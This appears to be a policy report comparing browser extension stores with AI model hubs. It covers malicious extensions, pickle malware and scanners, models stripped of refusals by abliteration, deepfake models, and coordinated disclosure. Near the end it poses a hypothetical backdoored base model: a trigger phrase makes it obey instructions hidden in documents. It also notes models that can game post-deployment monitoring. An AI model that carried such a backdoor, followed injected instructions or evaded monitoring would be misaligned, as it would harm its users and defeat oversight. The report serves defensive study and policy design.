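Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven extensions to Microsoft on 16 December 2025, and within a day Microsoft had confirmed that five were malicious and removed them. Before then, the main obstacle seems to have been that the warning had not reached Microsoft's reviewers. By contrast, the four big browser makers all blocked eMudhra's weak keys within three days of the problem coming to light, because they had a public report and were looking at the same certificates. Extensions are harder to match across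 the two stores because the two versions have different identifiers, and automatic compression can make the same code look different. Malicious developers also tend to use less similar names in the two stores, so the matching probably missed some cases.

An extension's removal from one store is a good reason for other stores to review it again, but removing it automatically would be unwise because Google sometimes reverses its own removals. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that returned to Chrome's store after a removal for malware. Google removed and reinstated one of them, a tool for unblocking the Chinese video site Youku, several times without its version changing.

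The stores also publish too little for outsiders to follow their decisions. Edge and Firefox give no reasons for removals, and studies of Chrome disagree on how many extensions Google removes. Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of 216,299 removals, a figure that includes extensions withdrawn by their own developers. Moreno and colleagues, who read Google's labels directly, attributed 79% of the removals in their data to Google. The two studies cover different periods, and the second has a category for minor violations that the first lacks, which may explain part of the difference.

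### Extensions that turn harmful after approval

Instead of building an audience, attackers can buy a popular extension or break into its developer's account. Security Boulevard gives PDF Toolbox and an extension that skips YouTube adverts as examples.

In December 2024, an employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and warned that the company's extension faced removal. The employee followed a link in the email and unknowingly gave the attacker permission to publish new versions of the extension. The attacker uploaded one that stole cookies and login details. It passed the store's review, and on Christmas Day browsers began installing it through automatic updates, which normally protect users. The extension had about 400,000 users, and the malicious version was available for roughly a day.

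It is not always clear how malicious code gets into an extension. ModHeader, a tool for web developers with over 1.6 million downloads, was pulled from the Chrome and Edge stores in July 2026 after researchers found spyware in version 7.0.18. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) does not explain how the spyware got into the extension. The part that collected the names of visited sites was off by default, but the encryption key and a daily upload schedule were already in place. SC Media warned that people who had already installed the extension were still at risk.

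Other attackers attract users with their own extensions. In June 2026 Microsoft removed 119 Edge extensions with about 2.6 million installs. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) attributes the extensions to a single attacker. They included ad blockers, translators and video downloaders, and according to Malwarebytes they worked as promised before they began downloading malware. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Pulls 119 Edge Extensions That Hid Credential-Stealing Code Inside Images* (2026) reports that the attacker used more than 90 disposable developer accounts. The extensions stayed inactive for days after installation, then stole Google passwords and website administrators' logins. The campaign ran undetected for at least two years, according to Paganini's *StegoAd* (2026).

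Each of these tactics weakens a different check. A reviewer who compares the extension with its description finds that it works as described, and a short test ends before the attack starts. A code scanner may miss what the attacker has hidden in an image, and banning one account leaves dozens of others. In October 2026, researchers also linked 319 Chrome extensions with 13.4 million installs to a scheme that redirected searches (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*).

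### Google's figure of less than 1%

In June 2024, Google answered its critics by reporting that less than 1% of all installs from the Chrome Web Store in 2024 "were found to include malware". *Computing* presented this as a share of extensions rather than installs. Moreno and colleagues collected extensions over four years, and Google had labelled about 1.5% of them as malware.

A share of installs is a sensible measure because it gives more weight to extensions that more people use, but this figure covers only the malware Google had already found when the year was less than half over. If malware typically stays in the store for 282 days, Google had probably not yet found most of the malware people installed that spring. The figure also leaves out extensions that broke other rules and non-malicious extensions with exploitable security flaws.

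Even 1% is a large number at this scale. Hsu and colleagues found over 1.6 billion active users across all Chrome extensions, counting a person once for each extension, and 1% of that would be 16 million. They also found that the extensions removed for malware over about three years had 280 million users in total, again counting some people more than once. We can't check Google's percentage against these totals, because Google did not publish the number of installs behind it. To make the claim checkable, Google would have to publish that number and revise the percentage as it finds more malware from the same months.

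## Checking uploads to a model hub

A model hub, like a browser extension store, has to find uploads that contain malware. It also has to decide what to do about models that work as their users wish but help them harm other people. Software can find most of the malware, but judging a model's behaviour is harder.

### How opening a model can run a program

A model's weights are numbers, but loading the file that stores them can run harmful code if the file uses pickle, the standard way to save objects in Python, the programming language of most AI research. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction, six of which can make Python load or call other code. This flexibility lets programmers save almost any object, but it also lets an attacker insert a command that the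 victim's computer runs while the model loads, with the same access to files and passwords as the program that opened it.

Hugging Face created another format, Safetensors, that stores only the weights. But over two recent quarters, its users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 Safetensors files. Pickle-based files will need checking until hubs and runtimes stop supporting them.

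### What the scanners look for

Hugging Face runs three scanners on every uploaded file: PickleScan, ModelScan and a commercial product from the security company JFrog. Such scanners usually read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions the file would call with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Hugging Face displays the results and leaves users to decide whether to trust the file.

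Such lists miss any dangerous function that nobody has listed. Attackers can also run the open-source scanners themselves and adjust a file until it passes. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had not flagged, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. Hugging Face quickly removed the models, and PickleScan's developers improved the scanner, but researchers have kept finding new gaps. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested 29 published evasion methods on four scanners, and no scanner caught them all.

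The lists also flag many harmless files. Attackers can use a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but a popular AI library also uses it in a settings file that it saves automatically. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are wrong. Users who see that many false warnings will soon ignore them.

Ohayon and colleagues trained a detector on the pattern of instructions in a file instead of a list of functions. On a scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 90% on files from Hugging Face, where existing scanners scored between 7% and 63%. It scored 81% on files other researchers had collected. The extension detectors in the previous section also did worse on unfamiliar material, so a hub that adopted Ohayon's detector should expect to retrain it.

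### Malicious models found in 2026

Ali and Case built a program, ModelShield, that loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. This record reveals when a model reads a password file and then sends data to an unknown server, even if the model's author disguised the code. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 of them on Hugging Face and the rest on ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

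Only two of the 41 were what Ali and Case call real-world malware. Most of the others started programs or opened network connections that a model doesn't need, and some were probably researchers' experiments. One of the two real attacks gave a stranger remote control of the computer. It was labeled as a version of Qwen2 that should have been about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. The site's scanners missed it for three days, and it was downloaded 108 times in that period. A hub could catch crude fakes like this one by comparing a file's size with the expected size of the model named on its label.

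The scanning continued until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, including two more pieces of real malware. One of these had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Automated tools probably made many of those downloads, since an unknown account rarely attracts so many people so quickly.

Running a model produces fewer false alarms than reading its file, but it misses attacks that stay inactive during the test. Ali and Case compared the two approaches on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that other researchers had assembled:

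| Program | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

In 23 of ModelShield's 37 misses, the hidden code ran but did nothing harmful, and usually just printed some text. Others needed Windows or software the test machine lacked. But an attacker could deliberately write code that waits for a certain date or input, as the makers of malicious extensions do. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

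Time is not a serious obstacle to checking uploads. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, not counting download time. Two copies could roughly keep up with new uploads to Hugging Face, and twenty could work through the 3 million models already there in about a month. The test excluded files over 5 gigabytes, so these estimates don't cover very large models, which would take longer.

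### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a hub than for an extension store, because malicious uploads are rarer on a hub. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a hub holds 2.5 million models, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a test catches 95% of the harmful models but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,500 | 2,375 |
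| Harmless | 2,497,500 | 24,975 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | 27,350 |

Fewer than 9% of the flags are right. In general, if p is the share of models that are harmful, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of harmless models it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the catch rate s. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are correct, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would bring that share to nearly half. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the 27,350 flags would take over 4,500 hours.

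Real scanners can do worse than this. Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 models from their collection. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious.

A hub can get much better results by giving the flagged models a second, slower test. If that test had the same error rates, it would leave 2,256 harmful models and 250 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes. Two scanners with similar lists will both flag the same harmless function, but a scanner that reads the file and a program that runs it probably won't. However, some harmful models pass the second test. ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious models in the group of 10,000.

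### How many models have lost their refusals

People call a model "uncensored" if it answers requests that most models refuse. Some makers fine-tune a model on examples that contain no refusals. Others use abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. Three studies have counted such models on Hugging Face: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026).

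| Study | How it searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 17,104 language models, mostly from searches for words such as "uncensored", up to July 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Safety-related keywords in names, tags and model cards, up to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories |
| 10a Labs | 17,727 results from keyword searches and known accounts, January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 repositories, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies |

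The three counts overlap, so they should not be added together. They also miss any model whose maker avoids the usual keywords. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face had over 700,000 language models in June 2024, but they did not examine them all. Their total also includes models that never had safety training to remove. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads. The 10a Labs count, about 0.4% of the 3 million models now on the site, is closer to the number of models that someone has deliberately altered.

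Both academic studies tested some of the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. (The preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%.) Some of the requests tested compliance with rules specific to China or the European Union, so "unsafe" covers more than help with crime. Lin and colleagues used different requests and found a similar contrast, with uncensored models answering 69% and others 23%.

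A hub could usually tell whether a model has lost its refusals by asking it a few dozen questions, but doing this for every upload would be difficult. Lin and colleagues estimate that just installing a model takes at least ten minutes, which for 3 million models comes to 57 years on one machine. They built a program that instead predicts whether a model has lost its refusals from its description, parent models and training data. The program was about 99% accurate, but half the models in that test were uncensored. If only one model in a hundred were uncensored, the same error rate would make more than half of the program's flags wrong. It also wrongly flagged an ordinary Llama model because the model card warned about unpredictable output. Penalizing models for such warnings would encourage developers to leave them out.

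Uncensored models are also becoming easier to make. According to 10a Labs, a tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

It is harder to find out what people do with uncensored models, because the models run on users' own computers. 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in 1,643 applications on GitHub that use them. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. This evidence is imperfect because careful criminals would not publish their code.

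### Models of real people and the rules against them

The problem is clearer with image models, because many of their makers say whom they depict. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", nearly all intended to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. They had almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of roughly 2,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Most deepfake models are adapters, which may take only 20 photographs to make.

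At the time of the study, both hubs had written rules that bore on these models:

- Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made for harassment or without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented.
- Civitai prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and all photorealistic depictions of minors. It let people ask for models of themselves to be removed.

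Civitai's rule on real people applied more to the pictures on its site than to the models. An uploader could advertise a model of an actress with non-sexual portraits, and users could then use it to make sexual images off the site. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai closed this gap by banning all models of real people.

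Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai but enforced it mainly after complaints. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models in a sample of 5,158 image models from Hugging Face. They found nearly 1,900 in a sample of 10,191 from Civitai, but that sample contained only adapters, so the gap between the sites is probably smaller than it looks.

Enforcement can work when a hub takes it seriously. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for generating photorealistic pictures of minors, but they did not look at private groups, where people may share such models instead.

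A ban on models of real people is also fairly easy to enforce at first, because software can search titles for names. But uploaders will adapt, and some models in the study were already named after a character instead of the actor who played the role.

### Why a hub struggles to moderate a tool

The uploader's description is much less useful for judging language models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that models are harder to govern than posts or videos because they both contain content and work as tools. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule, but cannot read the unlimited number of texts a model can produce. Whether those texts cause harm also depends largely on who requests them and why.

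Gorwa and Veale's main example dates from 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, fine-tuned an open model on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hatred. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board, and he uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it or launch it with a click. Staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale note that such a model could help researchers detect toxic speech as well as help others produce it.

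Delangue's first proposal shows that a hub, like a root program, has options short of removal. Hugging Face's mildest measure is a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which Lin and colleagues found on 1,916 (16.5%) of the uncensored models they studied. They treat this as the share that Hugging Face had identified as breaking its rules, but uploaders can add the label themselves, so staff may have reviewed a smaller share. According to Lin and colleagues, the company acts on uncensored models only after users report them.

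Requiring a login is a stronger measure, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who re-upload a restricted model often drop the original developer's login requirement.

### Reasons to keep uncensored models available

Researchers have good uses for models that don't refuse. People who build filters for hate speech or fraud need examples of both, which a model that refuses won't write. Evaluators need such models to measure how much a model could help an attacker. Security staff use them to test their own defences, and 16% of the applications that 10a Labs found were cybersecurity tools. Lin and colleagues turned the answers of the models they tested into a benchmark for other researchers.

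Openness also benefits developers of closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that they often adopt techniques, including ways of managing risk, that others developed using open models.

Some refusals are also worth removing. The model r1-1776 is among the most popular that Lin and colleagues classify as uncensored. Perplexity, an American company, made it by retraining DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that are politically sensitive in China. A hub that banned every model with weakened refusals would have to ban this one or justify an exception.

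These arguments support access for people with a reason to have the models, but not necessarily for everyone. They are much weaker for a model of a particular woman, made without her consent. Judging from these cases, the most workable policy is to delete models with a harmful purpose, such as making deepfakes or child abuse material, and to label or restrict general models that have merely lost their refusals. Hubs would make fewer mistakes that way, because a model's purpose often appears in its name, description or training data. Neither restriction nor deletion would stop a determined criminal.

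### Which extension-store practices would help

Chrome's store would have caught many bad extensions sooner if it had compared new uploads with those it had already removed. This should work equally well for malware on a model hub, since ModelShield's records of what each model does would be well suited to comparison.

Matching needs more care with uncensored models. Abliteration changes the weights only slightly, so a program that looked for near-copies of a banned model could easily flag the ordinary model it came from and hundreds of harmless fine-tunes. Matching works better for compressed copies. 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average. If a hub applied its decision on an original to every copy, its staff would have about 3,500 models to judge instead of more than 11,600. This would only work for copies whose uploaders name the original.

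Tracking repeat uploaders looks promising because a few accounts upload a large share of the models. On Civitai, one person uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. On Hugging Face, 22 accounts or groups made 31% of the original uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that five accounts received 60.6% of downloads. Many of these people are hobbyists who have built a following, so they have more to lose from a suspension than a criminal with a throwaway account.

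The hub should still look at each account before acting. Uncensored models make up about 80% of the busiest repackager's output but only 6% of the output of another in the top three, which has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Banning the second account would mostly remove harmless files. This method would also do little about accounts that upload only a few models, and about half of Civitai's deepfake uploaders had shared just one.

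It makes sense for human reviewers to start with the most-downloaded models, but automatic malware scans have to check every model at upload. The fake Qwen2 model had only 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it, too few to get a reviewer's attention. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm from deepfakes, because a model that makes deepfakes of a private person can ruin her life even if a former boyfriend is the only one who downloads it.

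For general uncensored models, a hub would do better to consider how easily people can install them. One family of such models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, chiefly because people can install it with a single command from the library of the runtime Ollama. The instructions for 43% of all the applications mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Reviewers who watched only Hugging Face's download counts would therefore miss much of the distribution. Ollama has fewer models to review than Hugging Face, and it probably has more influence over what casual users run because it chooses what its library offers.

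## Reporting flaws and getting fixes to users

Outsiders often find flaws in a browser before its maker does. The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private while the browser maker fixes it. This works well when one company maintains a program and updates every copy, but less well once other people have copied and changed the program, as they do with every popular open-weight model.

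### From a private report to a public one

A flaw in Chrome or Firefox normally goes through these steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it through a private channel. Browser makers often pay for good reports. Google (2026) lists a reward of $25,000 for one critical flaw among the 327 it fixed in Chrome 152.
2. Staff triage the report. They check that the flaw is real and new, reproduce it, judge how serious it is and assign it to a developer.
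3. The developer writes and tests a fix. Meanwhile the report is under embargo, so only the people working on it can read it.
4. The browser maker releases the fix. The browser downloads it in the background and applies it at the next restart.
5. The browser maker opens the report to the public. Google waits until most users have the fix, and longer if the flaw is in a shared library that other projects have yet to repair. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives several months as the normal wait for Firefox.

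Both browsers are open source, so anyone can read a fix in the public code before it reaches users. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, considers a public fix usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody labels it as a security fix. Attackers study the change, work out what it repairs and attack people who have not updated yet. The time they have to do this is called the patch gap.

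### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let the company responsible for a flaw decide when to publish the details. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore gives a company 90 days to release a fix, then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. It allows up to 14 extra days if the company commits to a release in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days. Google has made few exceptions. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

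The team has since changed when it publishes the details. Willis (2020) explains that in its first five years, the team used the policy mainly to make companies write fixes faster. But a fix only helps users who have installed it. Under the policy that Willis (2021) announced, if the company meets the deadline, the team keeps the details private for 30 days after the fix comes out. If a fix comes out on day 40, the team publishes the details on day 70.

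In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in products that depend on that supplier. Makers of those products often did not know a fix was coming.

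Companies mostly meet the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a fix, so companies had fixed 95.5% in time. Fixes also became faster, taking an average of 67 days in 2019 and 52 in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). The deadline may not explain all of this improvement, because the team studied different products from year to year and its samples were small. Schoen adds that companies may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other reports because they expect publication.

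Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another flaw anyway. This defence depends on attacks being expensive to build, and they have become much cheaper. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A Project Zero report usually gives an attacker more information than a fix does, since it often includes code that triggers the flaw.

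Easy attacks are not a clear reason for longer embargoes, though, because attackers can use the same models to find an unpublished flaw themselves. Once they do, each extra week of secrecy only leaves users exposed for longer. There is a stronger case for shortening the time a company needs to fix a flaw and deliver the fix.

### How Chrome and Firefox shortened the patch gap

Schoen could split the time to fix into stages for open-source browsers, because their code shows when each fix became public. The figures are average days for flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021:

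| Browser | Flaws | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

The fourth column shows the patch gap. Chrome's developers wrote fixes quickly, but the fixes were public for more than three weeks before release. Mozilla keeps a finished fix out of the public code until shortly before release, which increases the time in the third column and reduces the time in the fourth. Eight flaws are too few to show how much this helps, but it takes little effort and other open-source projects could do the same.

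Google shortened the gap mainly by releasing more often. Chrome's average gap fell from 35 days to about 15 after it moved to an update every two weeks, according to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023). Google switched to weekly updates in August 2023. A fix that becomes ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between releases, so the switch cut the average wait from 7 days to 3.5, which matches the reduction Google expected. Two releases a week, which Google was piloting in July 2026, would cut the average wait to 1.75 days.

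Google has released a major new version of Chrome every two weeks since Chrome 153 in September 2026. Its *Fresher features, faster fixes* gives the patch gap as one reason for the change. The slowest step is then waiting for users to restart the browser, which many people leave open for days. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes work on replacing parts of Chrome while it runs. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install an update if the user has closed every window.

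### Products that reuse Chromium

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project. Microsoft, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi build their own browsers from it, and many desktop programs contain a copy because their developers used Electron, a toolkit for writing programs with web technology. When Google publishes a fix in Chromium, the makers of all these products have to adopt it and release their own updates. Google warns that it doesn't control when they do.

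Browser makers usually release fixes quickly. Intego, an antivirus company, reported that for one flaw attackers were already using, Chrome, Edge and Vivaldi released fixes on the same day, Brave a day later and Opera four days later. Opera had not fixed a second flaw when Intego published its account, although the other four had.

Other products can fall much further behind. Cursor and Windsurf are code editors with built-in AI, built from Microsoft's editor VS Code, which contains Electron, which contains Chromium. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reports at least 94 known flaws in the old Chromium copies inside the two editors, which had 1.8 million users. The company, which sells security products, successfully attacked the latest version of each editor using one of the flaws. OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* reports that VS Code was up to date, while both editors were six major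 Chromium versions behind.

Delays can be long even within one company. *Aftershock* (2026) followed security fixes from Linux, the operating system core that Android uses, to Google's Pixel phones. The median fix took 181 days to arrive. Most of the delay came after the fix reached the version of Linux that Google maintains for all Android phones. The median excludes fixes that never arrived, so it understates the delay.

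Outsiders often can't tell when a fix reaches users. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table of the team's reports, listed 57 reports from 2026 as resolved by 3 November but gave the date of the first protected user device for only 11. The developers of FreeType, a library that draws text in many other programs, dealt with four reports in four days or less, but the table has no date for when any user received those fixes.

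Google has the same problem when it uses software from other projects. Chrome and its related projects depend on more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. In 2026 Google began moving Chrome's outside components to automatic updates, so that it no longer has to notice each flaw before adopting the newer version.

### What AI-found bugs did to browser makers in 2026

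Until recently, AI-written bug reports were mostly a nuisance. Anyone could produce a plausible report in seconds, but a developer needed much longer to find out that it was wrong. This changed when developers let models write and run test cases. Models could then report only the flaws they had reproduced.

Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found 271 of the 423. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It cautions that an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, so these were not 180 complete attacks. Outsiders reported only 41 of the 423. Two of the bugs Mozilla described had been in the code for 15 and 20 years.

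By March 2026, Google had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Triage alone used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes per report, sometimes longer. Software now filters out duplicates, reproduces the fault and passes the report to the right developer. AI models draft fixes for most flaws, and developers review them. Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* adds that the company tightened its guidance on which reports it would pay for.

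Both companies coped because they had staff and money. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Even at Google, the critical flaw that earned a $25,000 reward was reported on 27 March but did not appear among the fixes until August. A small project that received several hundred valid reports in a month would probably be unable to fix most of them before a 90-day deadline.

Products that lag behind Chromium are also worse off than before. Google's figures imply that the earlier versions averaged fewer than 47 security fixes each, so a product two versions behind would have lacked fewer than a hundred. A product still on Chrome 148's code when Chrome 150 came out lacked 1,072 security fixes. Those fixes were all public, and an attacker could ask a model to study them.

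### Bugs in the software that runs models

A runtime such as Ollama or llama.cpp is an ordinary program, so its developers can use the browser procedure unchanged. In May 2024, for example, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that a malicious model server could make Ollama write files where it shouldn't, which could let an attacker run code on the machine. Ollama's developers released a fix within days, and Wiz published the details the following month. The fix was a small code change that anyone could review, and it worked whichever model the user ran.

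Runtimes also have Chromium's problem with derivatives. Other programs include copies of llama.cpp, so when its developers fix a flaw, the maker of each program has to release its own update. An early notice like Project Zero's would help these makers as much as it helps phone manufacturers.

### Why a flaw in a model's behaviour is different

A model can also have a flaw in its behaviour. It might contain a backdoor, give dangerous medical advice or drop its refusals when a prompt includes a certain string of characters. Reporting such a flaw privately is still sensible, but the later steps of the browser procedure are harder to carry out.

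A developer usually fixes a flaw in a model by training it further, because the weights contain no faulty line to correct. This training changes weights throughout the model and may alter its answers to unrelated prompts. The developer might be able to put the repair in a small adapter, but nobody can confirm that the flaw is gone by reading the adapter. Someone has to test the repaired model on many prompts, and the flaw may survive in a form that the tests miss.

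Derivatives inherit the flaw too. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few base models, one unresolved weakness can make them all fail in related ways. Their examples include biases, vulnerability to hostile prompts and an ability to game post-deployment monitoring. Fine-tuning may weaken such a flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so each derivative needs its own test.

Publishing flaws is also riskier for open-weight models than for browsers. Project Zero can argue that its reports describe only one part of an attack, but a prompt that defeats a model's refusals is a complete attack that anyone can paste into a chat window. The same prompt may work on models from several companies. The danger from a browser flaw falls as users update, but a model file on a laptop doesn't update itself, so most users would still be unprotected after any waiting period.

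Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret does little good, however, when the person running the model wants the harmful output. That person can already remove an open-weight model's refusals with a few training examples, so they do not need the prompt. Reporting it to the developer may improve the next model and protect companies that offer the current one to the public, but it will not make that person's copy safer.

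### FLARE-AI and the forms people fill in today

Someone who finds a behavioural flaw first has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These include systems run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and public bodies such as the American cybersecurity agency CISA, as well as databases that collect accounts of AI failures. The paper also draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, held between June and August 2025.

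The systems had little in common:

| Feature | Result among the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Reporter may stay anonymous | 3 |
| Public disclosure possible | 9 |
| Operator coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Number of questions on the form | From 7 to 53 |

Many AI researchers did not know that these systems existed. Developers complained that reports omitted details they needed, such as the exact version of a model and whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a widespread flaw therefore has to fill in a separate form for each developer, and many people probably stop after the first.

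FLARE-AI is their proposed remedy, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence can be a crime.
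2. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six are compulsory, and a thorough report can answer up to 30.
3. The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
4. The reporter can download the file and stop there, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The site suggests likely ones and sends the report to all those the reporter selects.

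The site does not store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone trying to steal reports of unfixed flaws. Hugging Face helped design it, as did CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the response to software flaws. Researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

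The survey is weakest on open-weight models. All the developer-run forms it covers belong to American companies that mainly sell access to closed models. The researchers did not consult Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models. They acknowledge that they consulted mostly North American and European organisations, and they leave the study of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

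Sending one report to many recipients also conflicts with Project Zero's experience. By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those the flaw affects. It has seen wider sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down fixes and lead to inconsistent criteria for who is included. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, independently of the others. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

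1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 53% with 75. With several thousand, a leak would be practically certain. The 1% is invented, but at any realistic figure, a flaw couldn't stay secret once everyone who had fine-tuned a popular model was told about it.

### A backdoor in a base model with 5,000 derivatives

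Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in a popular open-weight base model with 27 billion parameters. Whenever a document contains a certain odd phrase, the model follows any instructions in that document. The law firm's adapter, the hobbyist's merge and the stranger's quantised copy from the earlier example all derive from this model. A hub hosts about 5,000 of its derivatives. The opposing side in a deal could hide the phrase in a draft contract and make the firm's assistant recommend bad terms.

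The researcher should first record the hashes of the affected files and how often the phrase works, then test some derivatives. If downloads are as concentrated as on Hugging Face as a whole, 1.5% of the derivatives, or 75 models, account for nearly all downloads. At ten minutes each, installing those 75 takes about twelve and a half hours of machine time, not counting the tests.

Backdoors in open-weight models could be reported in the same order as browser flaws, with one change. Someone who reports a bug in Chrome has little reason to suspect that Google planted it, but a model's developer, or one of its employees, might have planted the backdoor. An independent coordinator such as CERT should therefore receive the report on the same day as the developer.

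| When | Who learns of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer and a coordinator | Confirm the backdoor, look for its cause and begin a repair |
| Day 0 | The hub's security staff | List the derivatives that name this base as their parent and prepare notices |
| Days 1 to 7 | The largest inference hosts | Block the phrase on their own servers, which protects all their customers at once |
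| About day 7 | The public, without the phrase | Stop giving the model documents from people they don't trust |
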